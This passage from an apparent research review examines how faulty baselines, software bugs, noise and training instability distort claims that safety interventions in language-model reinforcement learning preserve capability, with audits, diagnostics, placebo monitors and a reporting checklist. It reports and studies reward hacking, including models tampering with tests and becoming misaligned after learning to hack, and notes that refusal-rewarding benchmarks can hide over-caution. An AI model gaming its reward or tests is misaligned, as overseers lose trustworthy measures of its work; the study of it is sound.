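| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

The SFT control trained on STAR-1 did not lose reasoning ability on average. Reinforcement learning beat it by only 1.4 points on one model and 0.4 on the other, but beat the other two SFT controls by 3 to 9 points. The damage from SFT therefore came mainly from the other two datasets.

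Even the differences on single benchmarks are small. The DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, fell by 1.7 points after SFT on STAR-1, or three or four questions. The same training raised Qwen3-8B's score slightly, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 1.2 points. The DeepSeek model's largest gain from reinforcement learning was on AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where it scored 2.7 points (less than one problem) above the STAR-1 control. Without a measure of how much scores vary between training runs, differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better for reasoning.

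Jia and colleagues also suggest that SFT harms reasoning by lowering entropy. At words such as "wait" and "but", where a model often reconsiders its approach, the DeepSeek model's entropy on AIME24 was 3.12 before training, 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1 and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. But accuracy on AIME24 rose slightly after SFT, from 46.3% to 46.9%, despite the lower entropy.

The researchers made some effort to treat the SFT controls fairly. For STAR-1, they followed its creators' recommended settings, with five passes through the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. For SafeChain and R2D-R1, they cut training to one pass because longer training badly damaged reasoning, but kept the other recommended settings. Different settings might have preserved more of the models' reasoning ability. In the experiments described earlier, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that training a small set of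 added weights avoided most of the damage caused by training all the model's weights, though nobody has shown that this would help with SafeChain or R2D-R1.

The comparison also gives reinforcement learning two advantages that have little to do with tuning. The first is the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which contains information about good and bad responses that the SFT runs never received. Using the same prompts on both sides doesn't remove this difference. The second is a KL penalty, which ordinary SFT lacks and which could account for some of the preserved reasoning.

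The example answers may also have suited one model better than another. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, and the DeepSeek model in this study had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses. After SFT on STAR-1, that model's score on a second safety benchmark, AttaQ, rose by 0.39, while IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny gained only 0.02. A weak SFT result on Granite may therefore reflect a poor match between the examples and the model.

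The STAR-1 control's results show no sign of instability or collapse. The study found that this form of reinforcement learning produced higher safety scores than SFT on STAR-1 in both models, without an overall loss of reasoning. A stronger control would sample several responses to each STAR-1 prompt from the starting model and fine-tune it on those that Skywork-Reward-V2 scores highest. SFT would then use the same reward model as reinforcement learning, and its examples would be in the model's own style. If the safety gap of 0.07 disappeared, the reward model would be a better explanation for it than reinforcement learning. The comparison should also test both models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, because AIR-Bench gives a higher score to a model that refuses more, and mathematics problems wouldn't reveal that it had become too cautious.

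## Audits that traced reported gains to faulty baselines

The best-documented false gains come from research on mathematical reasoning, where other researchers retrained or remeasured the baselines behind published results. They found badly trained controls, badly measured starting models, and the use of an algorithm that changes a model even when the rewards carry no information. Only the first is a training failure, but any of the three can make a method look better than it is.

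### Two software bugs in a standard control

Developers often train a reasoning model in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Newer "mixed-policy" methods combine the two, and several papers report that they work better than the two-stage approach. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines in many of these comparisons.

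One bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. When DeepSpeed moved the optimizer's work from the GPU to the CPU, only the first micro-batch's gradients reached the optimizer. With eight micro-batches of eight examples each, the model would learn from only 8 of every 64 examples. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024, and the developers have since accepted Limozin and colleagues' fix.

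The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework that uses DeepSpeed. The loss in SFT should be an average over all the tokens in the example responses. OpenRLHF instead averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch had 100 response tokens and another had 900, each token in the smaller one counted nine times as much as each token in the larger one.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each combination of fixes, using three seeds. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

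| SFT software | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss bug fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, a separate framework | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer bug accounts for 86–89% of the 5.7-point drop, depending on which bug is fixed first, and the loss bug accounts for 11–14%. The loss bug's effect is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

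The mixed-policy methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug affected only their controls. LUFFY, one of these methods, has published scores that average 52.7 on the same six benchmarks, about 4 points above SFT with both bugs but about 1 point below SFT without them.

Another method, SRFT, had a weak control for a different reason. Its researchers had trained the SFT control with a learning rate a tenth as high as the one in the LUFFY study and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated this, the control scored 48.3, which put SRFT's published average of 55.9 ahead by 7.6 points. With the LUFFY settings the control scored 53.8, and the lead shrank to 2.1. (SRFT's own paper reports 49.7 for its control, so its readers would have seen a lead of 6.2.)

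Adding the reinforcement learning stage put the standard approach ahead. It averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 43.7 on a smaller set, while the best mixed-policy method averaged 21.5. SRFT still led on science and general knowledge, with 62.5 compared with 59.9 for the standard approach.

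The audit has some gaps. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the mixed-policy methods, with one seed each, and their LUFFY run scored 46.3 in mathematics, below the 50.1 reported in the original paper. The standard approach scores higher than both, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the lower figure. They also couldn't fully check the SFT settings behind two of the methods, and they point out that a mixed-policy stage might still help a model that has had proper SFT.

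The faulty controls looked normal, which is the most worrying part for safety research. They didn't collapse, and their final scores differed little between seeds, so running more seeds would only have measured the wrong score more precisely. Their gradient norms were much too low, but this was obvious only in comparison with a run from other software. A safety study that compares SFT with reinforcement learning, as Jia and colleagues' study did, could have the same error if only its SFT runs used the affected software.

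### Starting models with scores that were too low

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They found that most reported a score for the untrained model well below what other researchers had measured for the same model. Possible reasons include an unsuitable prompt or sampling temperature, a limit on response length, and software that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format. If training mainly teaches a model to present its answers as the test expects, its score rises even though its reasoning has not improved.

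Chandak and colleagues didn't retest the models. They compared the papers' figures with those from Qwen's developers and from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, who had tested many models under one standard procedure. (Prabhu worked on both studies.)

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), is the best known of the seven papers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They reported a score of 49.4% for the untrained model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table shows the gains recalculated from the higher figure.

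| Reward during training | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the required format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher starting score, random rewards produce less than half the gain of correct ones, instead of about three quarters. But the last column subtracts scores from two different test procedures, and the better procedure might have raised the trained models' scores too. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, which gained 12 to 15 points over the untrained model under the same procedure. This fits the corrected gain from rewarding correct answers, but there is no such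 check for random rewards.

*Spurious Rewards* had noted that the model was very sensitive to prompts. A follow-up post by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, addresses the differing baselines and maintains that the results hold across several prompts. It also reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards had. This supports the team's view that the ability was already in the model, but also the auditors' point that much of the gain didn't require training.

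The other case is *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the untrained model, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

In a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues make a larger correction, attributing 29 points of the gain to better formatting and only 8.6 to anything else. Across six benchmarks, 7.0 of the 18.1 points remain after the correction.

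Their main comparison is more reliable. Training on 1,209 problems also gave 73.6%, and an error in the starting score can't change the difference between two trained models. Most safety studies also compare two trained models, so they are less exposed to this fault unless they report how much of the control's gain the intervention kept. For example, if a control ends at 78.5% and an intervention run at 75%, the intervention appears to keep 88% of the gain when the starting score is 49.4%, but 75% when it is 64.3%.

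Formatting could still distort a comparison between trained models if only one of them learns the required answer format. For example, training does little to teach the format to a model that earns its reward by tampering with the tests. That model's low score might partly reflect unreadable answers rather than lost ability.

### How much one model's score varies

Even a sound test procedure gives different scores on each run, because models choose their words partly at random. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls this sampling, and scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. They varied most on two small mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, and AMC 2023, where each of the 40 is worth 2.5. The model weights were the same every time, so this variation comes on top of the differences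 between training seeds.

Changing the sampling temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. A different model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged AIME 2024 scores over ten seeds. The Open-RS developers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning, but their three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. Reinforcement learning did help in some cases. The DeepScaleR model reached 37.0% and also improved on other benchmarks. In a safety study that tests capability once on 30 questions, this kind of noise could easily look like a capability loss or gain caused by the intervention.

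### An algorithm that learns from random rewards

Random rewards should not change a model's average performance, because no response is better than another. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this to test training algorithms in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025). On math problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two algorithms that follow the true gradient, RLOO and REBEL, kept performance flat with random rewards and improved it with correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably even with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

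Oertell and colleagues then tested the algorithms without a language model, using a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with the same average reward. REINFORCE favoured neither option, but GRPO drifted towards whichever one the policy was already more likely to choose.

Clipping can produce such a drift. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token should cancel. But once a token's probability has moved past a clipping limit, GRPO ignores pushes that would take it further and still applies those that bring it back. The upper limit never restrains very likely tokens, so clipping pulls them back after a large fall but never after a rise. Over many batches, this favours tokens that were already likely. (It requires several updates per batch, because the policy hasn't moved before the first one.)

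In a 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues use this clipping bias to explain their result. They had noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code without running it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, the shift to code would have raised the overall score by only 8 to 12 points, so the rest of the 21-point gain needs another explanation, such as better formatting.

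Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists two other explanations. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completes 3.8%. Or strong models may improve with little guidance, in which case the clipping bias would be too small to matter.

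An intervention run and its control usually share an algorithm and its biases, but the intervention can increase a bias's effect. For example, a faulty monitor can cause random updates in groups where the control makes none, and with clipping these updates may not cancel out. They could strengthen the model's existing habits and raise its score if those habits are good. This is hypothetical, and Wong and colleagues saw no sign of this benefit with their random monitor. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that GRPO is also biased towards longer responses, especially incorrect ones. An intervention that changes how often the model is wrong could therefore also change the length of its responses.

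### When surprising results hold

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such results extend to other models and tasks. They propose that random rewards help only when the model is already good at the task, meaning that at least one of several attempts is usually right. They call this condition "model-task alignment", which is unrelated to alignment in the safety sense. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Operation, BBH and SynLogic are sets of reasoning problems.

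| Model and task | Already good at it? | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Yes | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | Yes | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama, Operation | Yes | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | No | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, BBH | No | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | No | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |

The pattern mostly fits the proposal, except for Qwen's gain on SynLogic. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that either model had seen the Operation problems before, so memorized test questions can't be the whole explanation.

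The starting scores may be too low here as well. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the untrained Qwen model on MATH-500, higher than the 57.5% it reached here after training with random rewards. A model that often finds the right answer in several attempts but scores poorly on a single attempt may just be formatting its answers badly, so some of the skill that a little training seems to bring out could be better formatting.

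Wu and colleagues also trained models only by penalizing their wrong answers, which is relevant to safety methods that rely on penalties. On MATH-500, Qwen reached 68.7%, close to the 71.0% from ordinary training. On SynLogic, it stayed at 1.5% even though its entropy remained high. Training only on correct answers raised its SynLogic score to 24.8%. A researcher who tested only Qwen on mathematics might have concluded that penalties alone can teach a task.

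## Tests that separate a real benefit from a failed control

The audits found faulty baselines by retraining or retesting other researchers' models. A research team needs fewer resources to check its own control because it already has the training logs and saved checkpoints. The table roughly estimates the resources needed for a study with three control runs and three intervention runs.

| Test | Extra training, in full runs |
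|---|---|
| Read the logs | 0 |
| Test the finished models again | 0 |
| Restart a failed control from a checkpoint (three half-length branches) | 1.5 |
| Add a placebo intervention | 3 |
| Repeat both sides with a stabilizer | 6 |
| Try nine settings for the control instead of one | 8 |
| Train ten seeds on each side instead of three | 14 |

It makes sense to start at the top when a finished study has a surprising result. A team planning a new study should tune first, because every later run depends on the settings.

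### Reading the logs

The first check is a plot of every run's capability score over time, with the starting model's score for reference. A curve that rises and then drops suggests a collapse or reward hacking, while one that never rises suggests bad settings or a bug. A smooth curve doesn't prove that the control was sound, since the supervised controls that Limozin and colleagues audited looked normal despite a serious software bug.

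Researchers should define a failed run before they see which runs the definition would exclude. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* counts a run as failed if its reward drops by more than half and stays down. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), which covers neural networks in general, counts a run as failed if its final accuracy is below a minimum set for each kind of task, or if its loss diverges. Using both a drop rule and a minimum score is safer, because a drop rule misses a control that never learned, while a minimum score misses one that fell from a high peak but stayed above the minimum.

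The other signals help explain why a score fell or stalled, but each can also change for harmless reasons.

| Signal | Warning sign | Harmless reason for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Falls or never rises | The test has too few questions |
| Entropy | Falls to near zero or rises sharply | The policy has learned the task, or is learning a rare correct answer |
| KL from the reference model | Jumps | The policy is learning something new |
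| Gradient norm | Spikes or falls to near zero | One batch was unusual, or the policy already solves the problems |
| Probability ratios | Some become extreme | Small differences change the ratio a lot for rare tokens |
| Share of unanimous groups | Approaches 100% | The policy solves nearly every problem |
| Response length and truncation | Suddenly increase | The problems need longer reasoning |

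*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports that successful runs had many unanimous groups, in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on number puzzles of mixed difficulty improved from 67% to 79% accuracy, while the share of unanimous groups rose from 26–29% to 61–70%. Logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately would show whether a policy has learned the problems or is stuck.

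That doesn't work if the policy is hacking, because the reward treats every successful hack as correct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model until it hacked in about 100% of its responses. By then the advantages were close to zero and the model had almost stopped changing.

A falling KL divergence can look like recovery. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one run crashed after about 20 steps, and its four responses to each prompt became nearly identical. The gradient norm dropped from about 0.15 to 0.003. The KL loss then fell from 0.74 to 0.055, but only because the KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model. Entropy didn't reveal the failure either, since it ended at 1.27, similar to most of the study's other runs.

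Averages can hide problems too. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the two programs agreed closely on average, but in some batches the largest difference in a token's log-probability was close to 1, enough to change its ratio by a factor of about 2.7. In the run whose KL estimates stayed flat as its reward fell, the researchers could see the bias only after separating tokens with positive advantages from those with negative ones.

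### The order in which signals change

The sequence of changes is usually more informative than any single signal.

| First change | What tends to follow | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls | More unanimous groups, smaller gradients, a flat score | Entropy collapse, or a policy that has learned the task |
| Responses suddenly lengthen, or the two programs disagree more | Larger gradients, rising entropy, a sharp drop in score | Divergence |
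| Reward rises while real performance falls | A growing KL divergence, then unanimous groups | Reward hacking |
| More responses reach the length limit | More responses without a final answer | Truncation |
| None, because the score is low throughout | No clear sequence | Bad settings or a software bug |

Rising entropy seems to contribute to collapse as well as accompany it. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* tested four combinations of model and dataset. In all four, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply, and filtering out the updates expected to raise entropy the most kept training stable.

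The amount of warning in the logs varies. In the handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma reports that signals such as entropy changed 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly broke down. The reward also lagged 50 to 100 steps behind the model's real ability, so a short plateau does not necessarily mean the run has failed. These figures come from one practitioner's runs. *RAGEN* (2025) trained small agents on simple games. In one PPO run, the spread of rewards dropped at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In another game, both fell together at around step 10. Gradient spikes appeared between steps 90 and 170, when recovery was already unlikely.

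*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) found that no single indicator was reliable for every kind of failure. It also determined the order of its warning signs by looking back from known collapses, which can make an ordinary fluctuation look like a warning. Researchers should check how often the same sequence appears in runs that stayed stable.

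### Testing the finished models again

Retesting can show that a gap came from the measurement. If $n$ runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and repeated tests of one model vary with $\sigma_{\text{test}}$, testing each model $m$ times gives an average with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{m}\right)}$$

The rough estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ for the 2025 programming study is 2.7 points, and a $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ of 5 points is realistic for a small mathematics benchmark. With these values and three runs, testing each model once gives a standard error of 3.3 points, and testing it ten times gives 1.8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten tests per model for a similar reason. More tests can't bring the standard error below 1.6 points, because they don't reduce the variation between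 runs.

The control and intervention runs should also use the same machine. Chaudhry got identical responses when retesting a model on one machine, but accuracy changed by up to 2.3 points on another.

Truncated responses need a separate check, because a test that marks them wrong can make a model that writes long responses look less capable. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains a model on its own correct answers. On one set of training problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Counting every truncated RFT response as right and every truncated GRPO response as wrong reduced the lead to 7.8 points, and the opposite assumption raised it to 18.4. On a harder test, the length limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's responses, and Chaudhry drew no conclusion.

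### Restarting a failed control

If the control failed late, researchers can resume training from the last checkpoint before the first warning sign in the logs, which may appear well before the score falls. They can run one branch with the original settings and a new seed, and another with a lower learning rate.

| Original settings, new seed | Lower learning rate | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fails again | Stays healthy | Fragile settings |
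| Stays healthy | Stays healthy | Chance |
| Fails again | Fails again | Reward hacking, a bug or damage before the checkpoint |

Fragile settings don't fail every time, so two or three branches with the original settings are better than one.

Halving the learning rate doubled the time to collapse in Song and colleagues' experiments, so the branch with the lower rate has to run for longer. If the original control failed 100 steps after the checkpoint, a branch at half the rate has to survive for well over 200 steps before that is good evidence that it is stable. A lower rate also slows reward hacking, so a control that is reward hacking can look healthier for a while.

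Starting an intervention too late can make a curable failure look permanent. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) first trained models with rewards based on their own confidence, which lowered entropy, and then continued with ordinary GRPO for 40 steps. Accuracy recovered to 14.2% from a checkpoint with an entropy of 0.13, close to the 14.6% reached from an earlier, healthier checkpoint. Accuracy from the most collapsed checkpoint, with an entropy of 0.08, briefly reached 13.9% and then fell to 12.9%.

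A lower learning rate isn't always safer, either. *Linger and Lose* (2026) studies language models with very coarse number formats, outside reinforcement learning. Five small models collapsed as the learning rate fell to between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, although a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ was safe. To test recovery, the researchers returned three collapsed models to the safe rate and compared them with a fresh model trained at that rate. The restart test would also benefit from a fresh run, which can't carry over damage from the failed run.

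The restart should load the optimizer's saved averages along with the weights. Otherwise the restart changes the size of the first updates, which could prevent the failure by itself.

Researchers can rescue a failed control run to learn what went wrong, but they shouldn't report the rescued run in place of the failed one unless they also rescue failed intervention runs by the same rule.

### Adding a placebo

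A placebo intervention works like the real one but carries no information about the unwanted behaviour. If the real intervention penalizes responses that a monitor flags, the placebo penalizes random responses at the same rate. If the capability score rises about as much with the placebo, the gain probably comes from the disturbance itself, for example because penalties create reward differences in groups where every response would otherwise get the same reward. If the placebo runs score about the same as the controls, the gain depends on which responses the monitor flags.

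Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor with chance accuracy, which was almost a placebo. But it flagged half of all responses, while an accurate monitor flags very few once hacking is rare. A better placebo would copy the real monitor's flag rate at each step of the intervention run. Setting the rate by running the monitor live in the placebo run wouldn't work, because the placebo doesn't discourage hacking and the rate would keep rising.

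The placebo also has to match the distribution of flags across groups. Suppose a batch has 100 groups of eight responses, and the monitor flags all eight responses in ten of the groups. Every response in those groups loses the same amount, so the penalty doesn't affect their advantages. If the placebo scatters the same 80 flags at random, about 57 groups get at least one, and nearly all of those have reward differences that the real intervention didn't create. The placebo avoids this if it flags as many responses to each prompt as the monitor did.

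As with Wong and colleagues' random monitor, hacking could hide a stabilizing effect, so the placebo also needs a test in the clean environment.

Chaudhry ran a more extreme test, replacing the whole reward with a coin flip. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, while training with correct rewards and the same seed raised it to 78.7%. Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards raised a different model's score, so a placebo result from one model may not hold for another.

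Another of Chaudhry's runs rewarded any response that stated a final answer, right or wrong. Accuracy fell slightly, to 63.7%, when the model always chose its most probable next token, but rose from 42.5% to 60.3% when it sampled tokens at random. The same training can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on which capability score is used. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### Training with and without a stabilizer

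Training both the control and the intervention with and without a stabilizer tests whether the intervention's apparent benefit depends on unstable training. In the invented example from earlier, healthy controls score 30, a failed control scores 5 and every intervention run scores 28. If the stabilizer prevents the failure and changes nothing else, the failed control would score 30 instead of 5, and the intervention's 23-point advantage over it would become a 2-point deficit.

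| | Control runs | Intervention runs | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the stabilizer | 30, 30, 5 | 28, 28, 28 | +6.3 |
| With the stabilizer | 30, 30, 30 | 28, 28, 28 | −2 |

The apparent effect changes by 8.3 points, the size of the bias in the first comparison. Once neither side fails, only the intervention's true effect of −2 remains. If the effect had stayed at about +6 in both rows, unstable training would probably not have explained it. In that case, the intervention might have improved learning or prevented some harm that the stabilizer doesn't affect.

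If the benefit disappears once the controls are stabilized, the intervention may have been acting as a stabilizer, or the original control may have failed by chance. Three runs per cell are too few to tell which. If controls fail a third of the time and the stabilizer does nothing, all three stabilized controls will still survive in about 30% of studies. Even when no runs fail, comparing two effects takes twice as many runs per cell as measuring one effect with the same precision.

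A KL penalty is a poor choice for this test because it can also restrain reward hacking, so it might remove a real benefit along with the instability. A learning-rate schedule or a correction for training-inference mismatch acts less directly on the unwanted behaviour. Teams that can't remove the mismatch may be able to correct for it. The zero-mismatch study came close to its reference run by capping each token's ratio and discarding responses with too much total disagreement.

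Researchers should first check that the stabilizer works on the control. Zhang and colleagues tried several ratio corrections, and only one prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed the collapse but made it more complete than it was without a correction. A stabilizer can also be so strong that neither the control nor the intervention run learns much, which would make any intervention look harmless. Both runs should therefore end well above the starting model's performance.

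### Giving both sides the same tuning

Researchers can give the control and the intervention equal tuning budgets by trying the same number of settings for each, using the same amount of compute per attempt and choosing the best setting by the same rule. If the gap between the two closes, the original control was badly tuned. If the intervention outperforms the control only at learning rates where the control collapses, the intervention may be acting as a stabilizer.

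Chaudhry deliberately tuned the baseline, RFT, more than GRPO. RFT got nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each of three problem sets, or 27 runs, while GRPO used a single recipe based on published settings. GRPO still led by 8.4 to 10.9 points, so too little tuning of RFT probably doesn't explain the gap. On the mixed problems, RFT's validation accuracy ranged from 57% to 67% depending on the settings, although some of that range is noise from testing single runs on 100 problems. The 24 runs with unselected settings took 70.7 of the project's 252.7 GPU-hours.

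Choosing the best of several tuning runs inflates the reported score, just as choosing the best checkpoint does. Training again with the chosen settings and new seeds removes this error.

Giving the control and the intervention the same number of tuning runs can still be unfair if the range of settings suits only one of them. When the best learning rate is the lowest or highest one tried, the search should continue in that direction. Choosing the control run by its reward in a flawed environment would also skew the comparison, because it would favour the run that hacks the reward most.

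### Comparing runs and counting failures

Each training run counts as one piece of evidence for a claim about a training method. Jose and Stastny, for example, tested whether training a model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable would keep it from becoming misaligned after it learned to hack. They trained four models per condition with the documents and five without, and used a patched environment as a clean control. The error bars in their main chart pool test results across runs. They acknowledge that this can understate the variation between runs, so they repeated the analysis with one score per run and showed every run.

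The models with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and those without scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents seem to have increased misalignment. An exact permutation test measures how often a gap this large would appear if the labels on the nine runs were random. Of the 126 ways to divide the runs into groups of four and five, only the actual one gives so large a gap, so p = 1/126, or 0.008. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 divisions and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, so a study of that size can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold with this test, however large the effect.

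The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that an intervention preserves capability. With three runs on each side and a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, so a result of "no difference" is compatible with a substantial loss. Researchers should state the largest loss they would accept and check whether the interval excludes it. Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs needed on each side,

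$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect with a probability of 80%. With a $\sigma$ of 2.7 points, detecting the 2-point loss in the invented example would take about 29 runs on each side.

Failures need a test of their own. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely it is that chance would divide the observed failures so unevenly.

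| Failed controls | Failed intervention runs | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.087 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.033 |

If only one run fails, it has to be in either the control group or the intervention group, so a single failed control is no evidence that the intervention makes training more stable. Even four failures in one group and none in the other could be chance. The absence of failures is also weak evidence of stability. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability that ten runs all survive is $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 26%. The 26% limit given earlier for the ten clean controls is this one-sided 95% bound. For three runs without a failure, the limit is 63%.

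Dropping failed runs from the comparison of scores can mislead even when a study reports the failures separately, as Pant and colleagues' Countdown runs showed. The intervention's average may still include weak runs that would have failed without it, and nobody can tell which ones. A study should therefore report the failure counts and the averages both with and without failed runs.

Writing down the rules in advance makes it harder to choose whichever average looks better. Chaudhry fixed the hypotheses, the results that would refute them and the criterion for success before the first training run. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds and had the same sign on a harder test. By this rule, GRPO's 4.4-point gain from mixed-difficulty problems didn't count, because the three runs on easy problems ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%.

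Because of the plan, readers can also see that the baseline was repaired. During the first tuning runs, the RFT models often failed to stop writing, and truncation rose to 36%. Chaudhry corrected the training recipe, restarted all the tuning runs and logged the change before seeing any test results. Without the correction, the faulty baseline would probably have inflated GRPO's lead.

### When only one large run is affordable

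The cost of training often limits how many runs a study can have. Jose and Stastny's runs lasted only 24 steps each, which made it easier to repeat them with a 70-billion-parameter model. A developer training a frontier model for weeks may be able to afford only one intervention run, with one control or none.

With one run each for the intervention and the control, and a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs, the scores must differ by about 7.5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Repeated runs of a smaller model can show how often the control fails and whether the benefit remains when a stabilizer is added. The large run could still be unstable, since Song and colleagues found that the time to collapse differed between models.

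A developer could also train one model until just before hacking usually starts, save a checkpoint, and continue from it with and without the intervention. In the 2025 programming study, hacking emerged after about 80 of 200 steps. Two runs that shared the first 80 steps would take 320 steps in total instead of 400, and the developer could use the 80 saved steps for short extra branches with other seeds. However, this method only tests interventions that start late, and the branches don't show how much the shared first part would vary between seeds.

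If there is no control, the developer can report how the model's capability and hacking changed from the starting model, but not whether the intervention preserved capability, because the model might have learned much more without the intervention.

### A reporting checklist

A study that claims a safety intervention preserves or improves capability should report:

- each run's capability score and safety score, with its seed
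- the definition of a failed run, when the researchers chose it, and the number of failures on each side
- the average over all runs and the average over healthy runs
- scores for the starting model, the clean control and the unmitigated control under the same test procedure
- how many settings the researchers tried on each side and how they chose among them
- the learning-rate schedule, clipping limits, KL penalty and any mismatch correction on each side
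- the rule for choosing checkpoints
- curves of the log signals for every run, including failed ones
- the share of test responses that reached the length limit
- any restart, repair or change of plan, with the reason for it
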